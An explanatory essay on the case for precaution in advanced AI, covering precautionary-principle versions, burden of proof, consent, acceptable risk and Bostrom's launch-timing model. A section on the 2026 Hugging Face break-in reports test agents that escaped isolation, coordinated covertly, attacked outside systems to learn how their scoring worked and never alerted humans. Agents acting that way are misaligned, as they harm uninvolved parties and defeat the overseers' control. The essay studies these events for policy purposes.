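# The case for precaution in AI, and the safeguards proposed before advanced systems are built

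## What precaution means and which AI systems it concerns

Precaution in artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that the ability to build a system does not by itself justify building it. Its supporters want developers to put safeguards in place before building a system, and to answer for the risks they impose on others. Safeguards are technical, organisational or legal measures that reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. Proposals range from rules for hiring software to a ban on AI that would outperform people at nearly everything. Much of the vocabulary comes from environmental law. Most of the disagreement is about which systems to cover and who has to prove what.

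The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, famously expressed the opposite attitude in April 1954, when he testified before a US Atomic Energy Commission board that was reviewing his security clearance. The quotation archive WIST (2025) quotes the transcript: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". Oppenheimer added that people argue about what to do with the thing only after the technical success, and that this had happened with the bomb. This sounds more like a description of how scientists behave than like advice. Advocates of precaution want to reverse this order, so that people argue about use, and about who bears the risk, before the technical success.

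### Three versions of the precautionary principle

Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious or irreversible harm is no reason to delay protecting against it. The principle grew out of environmental and health regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces part of its appeal to cases like asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage.

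Later writers most often quote Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. In *Whose Precaution After All?*, the law professor Jonathan Wiener (2003) quotes a nearly identical sentence from a 1990 declaration from Bergen that doesn't mention cost. He also recounts that the United States first resisted a similar clause in the 1992 climate treaty, then got "cost-effective" added to it.

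Six years after Rio, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread and agreed on a more demanding text. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened the meeting. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". Unlike the Rio text, it does not require the harm to be serious or irreversible or the measures to be cost-effective, and it places the duty on companies and individual scientists as well as states. It also moves the burden of proof from the public to the proponent of the activity, who must produce the evidence. The process must be open, include the people affected and consider every alternative, including doing nothing.

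The two texts together contain three claims, each stronger than the last, and much of the disagreement over precaution arises because people shift between these claims.

The weakest claim, the version in the Rio Declaration, is that uncertainty does not excuse inaction. It rules out "we are not yet sure" as an argument but leaves the choice of measures open. Jonathan Wiener calls it unobjectionable but not very helpful, because decision-makers are never fully certain and still have to choose an action in light of risks and costs. That seems right, though the rule would still prohibit a company from refusing to test a model for dangerous abilities on the ground that nobody had yet demonstrated any.

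A stronger claim is that uncertainty justifies action. Anyone who makes this claim must specify how uncertain and how serious a harm must be to justify a measure of a given strength. In the economist Alan Randall's formula, quoted by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T calls for a remedy more potent than R. If E is very low, regulators act on guesses, but if it is very high, they are back to waiting for proof. For AI, the difficulty is whether the evidence exceeds E. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, grants that the possible harms of AI are grave enough to trigger the principle but doubts that the evidence is good enough, since experts disagree so sharply about both dangers and benefits. This objection counts against the claim that uncertainty justifies action, but not against the Rio version,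 which applies precisely when experts disagree.

The strongest form of precaution requires the builder to show that an activity is safe before starting it, whereas in many fields an objector has to show that it is dangerous before a regulator can stop it. New drugs in the United States have long had to pass a safety review before sale. This form of precaution also draws the most criticism. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, rejects it as "literally paralyzing" because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so a consistent follower would have to forbid both. Jonathan Wiener adds that a standard of "no harm" would amount to a ban, and that medicine, manufacturing and precautionary regulation itself would all fail it.

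Both criticisms apply to a demand for absolute proof, which few defenders make. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the builder has to establish safety to a set threshold, and it is a common misconception that certainty is required. The dispute is then about where to set the threshold and what evidence counts. The philosopher Daniel Steel also answers the charge of paralysis. On his account, a version of the principle may recommend a precaution only if the same version does not also recommend against it. If halting a technology would itself create a threat of the kind that triggers the principle, that version cannot recommend the halt. Whether this is enough to defend the strong claim depends on the case, since someone still has to compare the dangers of building with those of not building.

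There is also a practical argument for placing the burden of proof on the builder. A company that may proceed until somebody else proves danger has a reason not to look for problems, and requiring it to demonstrate safety gives it a reason to look. Under a milder arrangement, objectors produce some evidence that a serious harm is possible, and the builder supplies the information needed to judge it. This suits AI fairly well, because developers know far more about their own systems than outsiders do.

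Governments apply different versions of precaution to different risks. Wiener and Rogers (2002), in *Comparing Precaution in the United States and Europe*, found that neither region was more precautionary overall, and that the degree of precaution depended more on the particular risk than on the general style of regulation. For AI too, the version that makes sense depends on the system.

### Ordinary AI, advanced AI and the line between them

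Whether an AI system calls for precaution depends mostly on whether people can notice a failure and reverse it. The reasoning behind this test is old. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that machines act so much faster than people that human criticism of them may come long after it matters. An off-switch doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

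Ordinary AI is built for a bounded purpose, and its failures hurt people but can still be corrected. For example, a program that ranks job applicants might mark down qualified women, some of whom will never get the jobs they should have had. But the employer or a regulator can compare the outcomes, find the pattern, withdraw the program and pay compensation, and what they learn can improve the next program.

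Advanced AI means the most capable general systems and their successors, whose failure might be too large or too fast to correct. Suppose an AI system does much of its developer's research and has acquired an aim that nobody intended. If it hides that aim while helping design later systems, the developer may not discover the problem until those systems share the aim and have spread too far to recall. Much of the argument over precaution concerns how plausible this kind of hypothetical is.

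Intelligence is a poor guide to whether a system calls for precaution. In interviews by Conn (2017), in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, the computer scientist Dan Weld recalled that an automated trading system at the firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, whereas AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's far more intelligent program for the board game Go, could not hurt anyone. Weld attributed the immediate risk to autonomy, meaning what a system has the power to do and what constrains it. Knight's loss was irreversible for the firm, but society could absorb it, so by the test it was an ordinary failure. The scale of the harm makes the difference. Norbert Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of launching a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity first.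 If the scoring of the games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Such a machine would fail the test despite its narrow purpose. Precaution therefore usually concerns advanced AI, but it also applies to a few narrow systems that are given enough power.

Three more terms recur in this debate. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Norbert Wiener expressed this idea early, writing that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing it until certain conditions are met. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems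 doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, while people play a shrinking part.

As of late 2026, the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, alone or in large teams. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies.

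These frontier models, the most capable of their time, are borderline cases. Most of their mistakes can still be caught and corrected, as when a user spots a wrong answer or a developer retrains the model or restricts its use. But an agent can take many steps before anyone reads what it did. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. A model that helps to build its successor may also pass on an undetected fault. None of this makes today's failures generally irreversible, but each makes failures harder either to notice or to reverse, and the test requires both.

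It is also hard to tell when systems are nearing the line, because abilities arrive without much warning. Holden Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, describes a test of everyday language understanding in which a program has to work out what "it" refers to when a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big. In 2016 the best entrants for a cash prize barely beat chance. By 2019 programs had reached 90 percent, roughly the human level. Researchers suspected that the programs were using tricks and wrote a harder set of questions, on which a 2022 model scored 96.1 percent against 94 for people. Karnofsky argues that it is inherently hard to regulate risks that do not exist yet, but that waiting until they are well understood could mean waiting until the danger is already too high. This is the best reply to the doubt about evidence that Ethics Unwrapped raises,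 although it shows only that proof of the danger may come too late to be useful, not that the danger is real.

### Earlier calls for precaution in AI

Norbert Wiener wanted builders to be sure of a machine's purpose before they started it. Forty years later Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, asked whether they should build some machines at all. His essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in 2000, grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves, which could let a single accident or attack spread into a disaster. He thought computing power might make an intelligent robot possible by 2030. Joy rejected escape into space because people might take the danger with them. He also rejected defensive shields because they would come too late and have side effects at least as dangerous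 as the threats they guarded against. He saw only one remaining option, "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, made on the reasoning that such weapons are hard to invent but easy to copy. He acknowledged that the comparison fails in some respects. Governments had developed nuclear weapons in their own laboratories, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. But companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and the civilian and military forms were hard to separate. Checking that everyone had stopped would therefore require inspection on an unprecedented scale, which would compromise privacy and trade secrets.

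The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 were far milder. They came out of a meeting that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, held at the California conference centre where biologists had debated the hazards of DNA research in 1975. One of the 23 principles concerns catastrophic and existential risks (an existential risk threatens human extinction or something comparable). In the wording that Conn reproduces, such risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact", with no requirement to stop development.

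The philosopher Patrick Lin told Conn that everything depended on the meaning of "commensurate", which could refer to the probability of a harm, its size, or the two multiplied together. Lin's example was a catastrophe for the whole world with a probability of 0.000001 percent. Multiplied by eight billion lives, that comes to 80 expected deaths, which would warrant little attention, but by size alone the catastrophe would outrank every war in history. Calculating an expected impact also requires a probability, and the precautionary principle exists largely for cases in which nobody has a good one.

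Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep advanced AI safe, objected instead that effort should depend on how much good it can do. A smaller risk that people can reduce may therefore deserve more attention than a larger one they cannot. His own draft called for "extraordinary care" in developing machines that match or exceed people at learning and planning across many fields, and for enough trust among research groups that none would feel pressure to cut corners on safety.

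## Why being able to build a system is not reason enough

Norbert Wiener, Joy and Soares asked for different degrees of caution, but most arguments for precaution in advanced AI take the same few steps:

1. An advanced AI system could do grave and irreversible harm.
2. Nobody knows how probable that harm is.
3. People can control a technology more easily before its release than afterwards.
4. The risk falls on people who have not agreed to it.
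5. The builder therefore bears the burden of proof, and must show that the system is safe enough before going ahead.

The conclusion about the burden of proof also depends on the assumption that anyone who exposes others to a grave risk owes them evidence that the risk is acceptable. Most people accept this in everyday life. The mathematician Häggström (2025) illustrates it with a taxi ride in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, but any sane passenger would decline, because the jump would save only five minutes and have a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car.

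Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. He notes three differences: nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, far more is at stake, and the driver at least asked permission. He argues that all three call for even more restraint from Altman than from the driver, but only the lack of permission clearly supports that conclusion. The unknown probability might be far below 1 percent, and the stakes include the good that a model could do for millions of people as well as the eight billion lives that a rogue system might end. OpenAI released GPT-5 that month and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't settle whether the decision was sound, since a driver who clears the gap has still risked the passengers' lives.

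### Grave harm of unknown probability

Häggström argues in three steps that catastrophe is possible. First, a machine could far exceed people in the abilities needed to take over the world, since evolution probably has not reached the upper limit of intelligence and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain. Second, such a machine may arrive fairly soon. Third, unless its makers align it, it may develop goals of its own and put them ahead of human welfare.

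Häggström considers the timing the most debatable part. The claim about goals rests partly on the theory that high intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, and that a system can pursue almost any goal better if it stays switched on and has more resources. It also rests on experiments in which models misbehaved despite their developers' efforts. He rejects the objection that software confined to a text window cannot hurt anyone, because AI agents already use the internet and a sufficiently persuasive system could get people to act for it.

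This shows only that a catastrophe is possible. The philosopher Hopster explains that writers on precaution usually require a feared outcome to meet a minimum standard of plausibility, so that nobody has to guard against every imaginable disaster. A catastrophe from advanced AI probably meets that standard. There is a reasonably specific account of how it would happen, and in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

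Sunstein's *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses situations in which people can list the bad outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is, and suggests that AI may present some of them. One way to decide without probabilities is the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An article in Lawfare recommends this rule for AI, arguing that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even before anyone can quantify the costs and benefits.

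Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would stop people from crossing the street if they applied it to every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore restricts it to cases that meet three conditions he took from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that those outcomes must be realistic.

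For advanced AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about reaching a cure sooner. The condition fits better if the choice is between building with and without safeguards, since the careful builder gives up little except time. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) doubts that Gardiner's principle captures what people mean by precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture this better, and that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. If that is right, regulators may do better to judge each AI safeguard on its merits than to look for one correct principle.

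Gardiner's conditions also help to answer Sunstein's charge that the precautionary principle leads to paralysis. Sunstein argues that people still believe the principle guides them because they feel losses more keenly than missed gains and trust nature more than technology. They also overrate dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to how improbable those dangers are, and overlook the side effects of regulation. The point about vivid dangers is relevant to AI because many people grew up on films about murderous robots. But judging danger by what comes easily to mind can also make people complacent about catastrophes that have never happened, since they have no memory of them.

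But Sunstein is criticizing a broader principle than the one argued for above. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, a shorter statement of his case, he describes the strong version of precaution as not limited to serious or irreversible damage, whereas the argument about advanced AI is. The legal scholar Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends even the strong version. He denies that it ignores trade-offs and values it mainly for making firms research the dangers of their products in advance.

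Daniel Steel gives a more systematic reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He asks decision-makers to reject any rule that scientific uncertainty could paralyse, and then to specify the harm, the evidence and the precaution, which he calls a tripod. His consistency test bars a rule from recommending both for and against the same precaution. If several precautions pass, he asks decision-makers to choose the one with the lowest costs.

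Suppose regulators decide to act on any scientifically plausible threat of human extinction. Under that rule, they could not recommend a permanent halt to AI if it left humanity exposed to another such threat that AI could have averted. They could recommend making a developer spend a few months testing one model before training the next, because that would hardly create a threat of extinction. Steel's scheme therefore does not rule out all precautions, but drastic measures need a much more careful defence than modest ones.

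### Control before release, and the value of waiting

David Collingridge, who studied the politics of technology, gave the classic account of why timing matters in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Advocates of precaution tend to quote the point about the difficulty of late changes, while their opponents quote the point about the difficulty of predicting harm early. Collingridge favoured choices that people could monitor and correct cheaply.

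Häggström points out that users keep discovering new abilities in frontier models for many months after release, so developers learn some of what they need to know only when control has become harder. Waiting is worthwhile if developers can learn it some other way in the meantime.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the economics of this problem for the development of natural areas. Someone who preserves a valley can still build a dam there later, but flooding it cannot be undone. Waiting therefore has a value of its own, which economists call quasi-option value and the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

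A made-up example shows how much depends on learning. Suppose a new AI system has a 90 percent chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 20, and a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of 100. Waiting one period reduces the value of any later outcome by 5 percent.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 | 8 |
| Wait, learn which case holds, build only if safe | (0.9 × 20) ÷ 1.05 | 17.1 |
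| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 8 ÷ 1.05 | 7.6 |
| Wait for a test that catches half of dangerous systems and wrongly rejects a fifth of safe ones | (0.9 × 0.8 × 20 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 100) ÷ 1.05 | 9.0 |
| Build now, if people could undo the harm for a total loss of 5 | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 5 | 17.5 |

Building the system now has a positive expected value, but waiting and studying it first has more than twice that value, because it keeps nearly all of the gain and avoids the whole loss. A pause during which nobody studies the system is slightly worse than building now, since it only postpones the same gamble.

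Waiting for a test is worth less when the test is imperfect. The mediocre test in the table barely justifies the delay. If it wrongly rejected 30 percent of safe systems instead of 20, waiting would be worth only 7.2, and the developer would do better to build now.

The probabilities are invented, and the argument for precaution assumes that nobody knows the real ones, but the result does not depend much on the 10 percent chance of danger. With the same gains and losses, waiting for a full answer beats building now whenever that chance exceeds about 0.9 percent, so a decision-maker who cannot tell 2 percent from 20 would still know to wait. It is harder to know whether waiting would provide the answer. Caution can also do irreversible harm, for instance if a patient dies before a treatment arrives.

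The last row of the table, where people can easily undo the harm, comes close to the case for "permissionless innovation", which the policy analyst Adam Thierer defends in a 2014 book of that name. He wants governments to let people try new technologies by default and to deal with problems if they appear. He argues that a society that plans for every worst case will miss out on the best ones. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) similarly considers frameworks derived from the precautionary principle unsuitable for large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and prefers to regulate specific applications case by case.

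For ordinary AI, Thierer's default is often right. A company that releases a mediocre scheduling program learns more from a month of use than from a year of study, and can withdraw it. In the example, building now is the better choice when the loss is 5 but much worse when it is 100. Thierer allows an exception if someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. This puts the burden of proof on objectors, who might not be able to make that case about an irreversible harm until it is already happening.

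The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. That would leave time to adapt, so they prefer resilience, meaning the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, to policies that try to keep dangerous AI from existing. They argue that limiting who may build AI would concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure.

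Much of this is compatible with precaution. Better computer security and reliable reporting of accidents would be useful whether or not superintelligence is close. The disagreement is about the first premise. Resilience answers the argument only if AI cannot cause harm too severe to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such harm speculative and warn that drastic measures against it would make ordinary harms worse. If they are wrong about the scale, resilience alone would not protect against the most serious harm.

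### Consent, and why the medical model does not fit

The taxi passenger can refuse, and so can a patient, whose informed consent a surgeon needs before operating. Häggström thinks that giving everyone exposed to AI the same right cannot work, and he draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson to explain why.

A patient who refuses an operation stops only that operation. If eight billion people each had a veto over an AI system, a single refusal would stop it for everybody. The same rule would have blocked nearly every large engineering project in history, along with the wealth those projects created. But if a majority can overrule the people who object, the objectors still bear the risk. Hansson does not consider this informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". This problem also arises with geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, which Häggström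 considers perhaps the closest comparison in the literature.

He argues that AI companies need democratic consent, rather than the consent of every individual. That would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand the subject, and in 2025 he saw neither. He would ask for this consent even if nobody feared a catastrophe, because the companies' success would also upend work and much else in people's lives.

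Democratic consent would be incomplete because no electorate includes everyone at risk. American voters could authorise American companies to proceed, but a loss of control would also affect people in Brazil or Kenya and future generations, none of whom can vote in American elections. A treaty might represent more of the people affected, but not all of them. Using AI products does not amount to consent either. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not accepted whatever its successors might do, and people who have never used one face the same danger.

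Lack of consent alone is not enough to forbid a project, because that rule would forbid far too much. But it does increase the builder's obligations. People who cannot refuse a risk have a stronger claim than people who chose it to see the evidence and to have someone independent check it.

### Responsibility, and the claim that someone else will build it

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that duties can exist without agreement. His model was a parent's duty to a newborn, who has agreed to nothing and can offer nothing in return. The parent is responsible because the child is vulnerable and the parent has power over it. Jonas thought that modern technology gave people similar power over distant strangers and future generations, and that their responsibility had grown to match. He concluded that nobody may gamble with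 humanity's existence, even in the hope of a great improvement. When forecasts conflict and the stakes are that high, he wanted decision-makers to give more weight to the gloomy forecast than to the hopeful one.

By Jonas's reasoning, builders owe evidence to the people they expose to risk because the builders hold the power and those people cannot protect themselves. His advice to give gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones is easier to attack. Sunstein could reply that some gloomy forecasts are about not building AI, such as a pandemic that a more capable system might have stopped. Jonas's rule gives clear guidance only if exactly one option puts humanity's existence at risk.

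Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that developers who create a new kind of intelligent being are also responsible to that being, and must ensure the conditions under which it can flourish. Klotz also argues for caution on evolutionary grounds, even about well-aligned AI. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because humans are too young a species for us to know how long they will last, but the argument about responsibility does not depend on it.

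AI companies often respond that if they don't build the system, someone else will. Häggström quotes Altman as saying in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", echoing Oppenheimer. He lists this reasoning as one of four likely reasons why the companies press ahead. The others are each company's belief that humanity will be better off if it gets there first, overconfidence about solving alignment in time, and ordinary commercial incentives. He admits that speculating about other people's motives is risky, but insists that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it.

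The claim that a rival will build a system anyway does not seem to justify building it, although it does matter to the consequences. If a rival is certain to build the same system on the same day, one company's restraint may achieve little. But a taxi driver about to jump a bridge with passengers aboard could equally say that another taxi was about to do the same. That would not give him permission to risk his own passengers, and a second jump would add a second chance of a crash. The claim also tends to become true when every company relies on it. If anything, it supports rules that bind all the companies at once.

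The argument that a careful company should build advanced AI first is stronger, because a responsible leader might make the outcome safer. Häggström describes how often people have acted on it. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and distrust of OpenAI then led to the founding of Anthropic and later xAI. Each new company set out to be the responsible one but also added another competitor. A company that says its system will reduce the overall danger should have to support that claim with evidence, as it would any other safety claim.

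### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. A 2026 report by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives the findings of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI.

The agents were working on a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a service that OpenAI used for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They had already found a shortcut to the secret strings, but expected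 the scoring program to reject answers that did not come from the specified flaw. Most of them hoped the attack would show them how the scoring worked. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on July 10. Early the next day it discovered how to extract files with a malicious dataset, and by that afternoon another agent was running its own code on the company's servers. Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found a few agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

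The incident most directly supports the premise about consent. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The agents also took over the workspace of a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base, and that customer had not agreed either. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents reached other outside systems as well. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20.

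The Hugging Face incident gives some support to the premise that nobody knows the probabilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws. Any confident estimate of the risk beforehand would probably have been too low. Still, one break-in doesn't show how often such things happen, let alone how likely a catastrophe is.

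The evidence on early control is mixed. Because the main model was an unreleased research system, OpenAI could deactivate it and lock away its weights afterwards, which nobody could have done with a published model. But the harm happened before any release, and OpenAI had left off many of the protections it gives its customers. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT set-up reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. Precautions therefore need to start before release, and the premise should be that control is easier before a system runs with access to anything it could damage.

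The incident does not show that AI can do grave and irreversible harm. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models, closed the flaws, and rebuilt the affected machines. METR rarely found agents reasoning about how to deceive people, and at least one agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk. The investigation did not cover the extent of the damage or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. OpenAI set the dates that the investigators examined. The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and the model they used had taken part in the attack.

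Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly claim Hugging Face's recovery as a success for resilience. The company used AI to detect the attack and reconstructed it in hours rather than days. Commercial models refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used a model with published weights that it could run itself. Safeguards hindered a defender in this case, which is an argument against restricting access too tightly. Slow adoption, however, offered no protection, because the main model had no customers and did its damage from inside the developer's own test.

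The incident shows that OpenAI was best placed to prevent the harm, though it cannot settle who ought to bear the burden of proof. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the warning signs did not reach the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5. The company already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. Hugging Face could not have known any of this. OpenAI has since adopted a small version of the rule for itself. When one of the most severe alerts sounds, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

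## How much risk is acceptable, and what delay costs

A developer who must show that a system is safe enough needs to know how much risk is acceptable, because testing can never bring the risk down to zero. There is always a case for more research. Häggström recalls that before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, three physicists examined whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead. Anyone who wants precaution without a permanent halt therefore needs a rule for when to stop waiting and proceed, known as a stopping rule.

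Häggström would not object to a new model with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of ending civilisation, since he thinks crossing a street is more likely to set off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product. But he does not treat this figure as decisive, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can justify almost anything. If the calculation includes 10¹⁶ possible future people, the same one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 billion expected deaths. With the largest estimates of the future population, even a 10⁻³⁰ risk looks intolerable, and so does crossing a street.

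The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that people judge the limit for themselves. His "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2 percent, reasoning that humanity faces many other threats and advanced AI might help against them. Häggström gives no figure for his own limit, but he thinks the present risk is at least 10 percent and far above anything he would accept.

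He also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below half at the 35th release (49.3 percent). Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2 percent would mean limiting each to about 0.06 percent. A limit therefore has to cover a whole period of development and every company taking part in it.

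### Bostrom's surgery comparison

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make extinction from AI a serious subject, so his recent argument for accepting a high risk of it shocked some of his admirers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ordinary mortality. About 62 million people die each year, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

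His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. It counts only people who are alive today, and asks which choice gives them more years of life on average. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes that everyone's yearly risk of death would fall permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

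(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent.

The limit depends heavily on how much people would gain from success. If success added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would rise to 67 percent.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't settle when to act. A patient facing certain death might accept an operation that kills 97 percent of patients, but would still prefer to wait a year if a much better surgeon would be available by then. Bostrom agrees and devotes most of the paper to timing.

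### How long to wait

Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. (The earlier example of a developer who waits for a test result involved the same kind of trade-off.) A simplified version of Bostrom's timing model makes the balance easy to see. It assumes that:

- superintelligence arrives in a single launch, which either succeeds completely or kills everyone
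- the risk of failure starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *k* a year
- until the launch, there is a constant yearly chance *m* of dying from something else, and after a successful launch there is none
- the only aim is to reach a successful launch alive.

The chance of doing so by launching after *t* years is e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*), where *p* = *p*₀e^(−*kt*) is the risk that remains. Waiting a little longer improves the odds in proportion to *kp* and worsens them in proportion to *m*(1 − *p*). The two are equal when

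*p* = *m*/(*m* + *k*),

and that is the best moment to launch. If the risk is already lower than this, waiting does more harm than good.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. An average person with 40 years left has a yearly chance of death, *m*, of about 2.5 percent. The best risk at launch is then 2.5/(2.5 + 10), or 20 percent, which takes about 9 years to reach. But if all that matters is whether humanity survives, *m* becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out the species. If that is 0.1 percent, an invented figure, the best risk at launch is about 1 percent and the wait is about 39 years.

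| Launch | Risk at launch | Chance that an average person alive today reaches success | Chance that humanity reaches success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After 9 years | 20% | 64% | 79% |
| After 39 years | 1% | 37% | 95% |

The long wait almost doubles humanity's chance of success, but leaves the average living person worse off than launching now with a 50% chance of success. People who agree about every fact in this example could still disagree by 30 years about when to launch. But at least some waiting is better than launching now, both for humanity's chance of success and for the average living person.

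The rate of safety progress matters as much as the starting risk. For the average person in the example, the best wait falls to about 5 years if the risk drops by 50 percent a year, because the work is soon done. If it drops by 2.5 percent a year or less, it is best in the model to launch at once, because people die faster than the odds improve. Bostrom finds the same pattern, and recommends long waits only when the initial risk is very high and progress is neither very fast nor very slow. In his full model, however, it is best never to launch if the risk is extreme and hardly falls at all. Slow progress on safety can therefore be a reason to hurry. This uncomfortable result arises only because the calculation gives so much weight to the deaths of people now alive.

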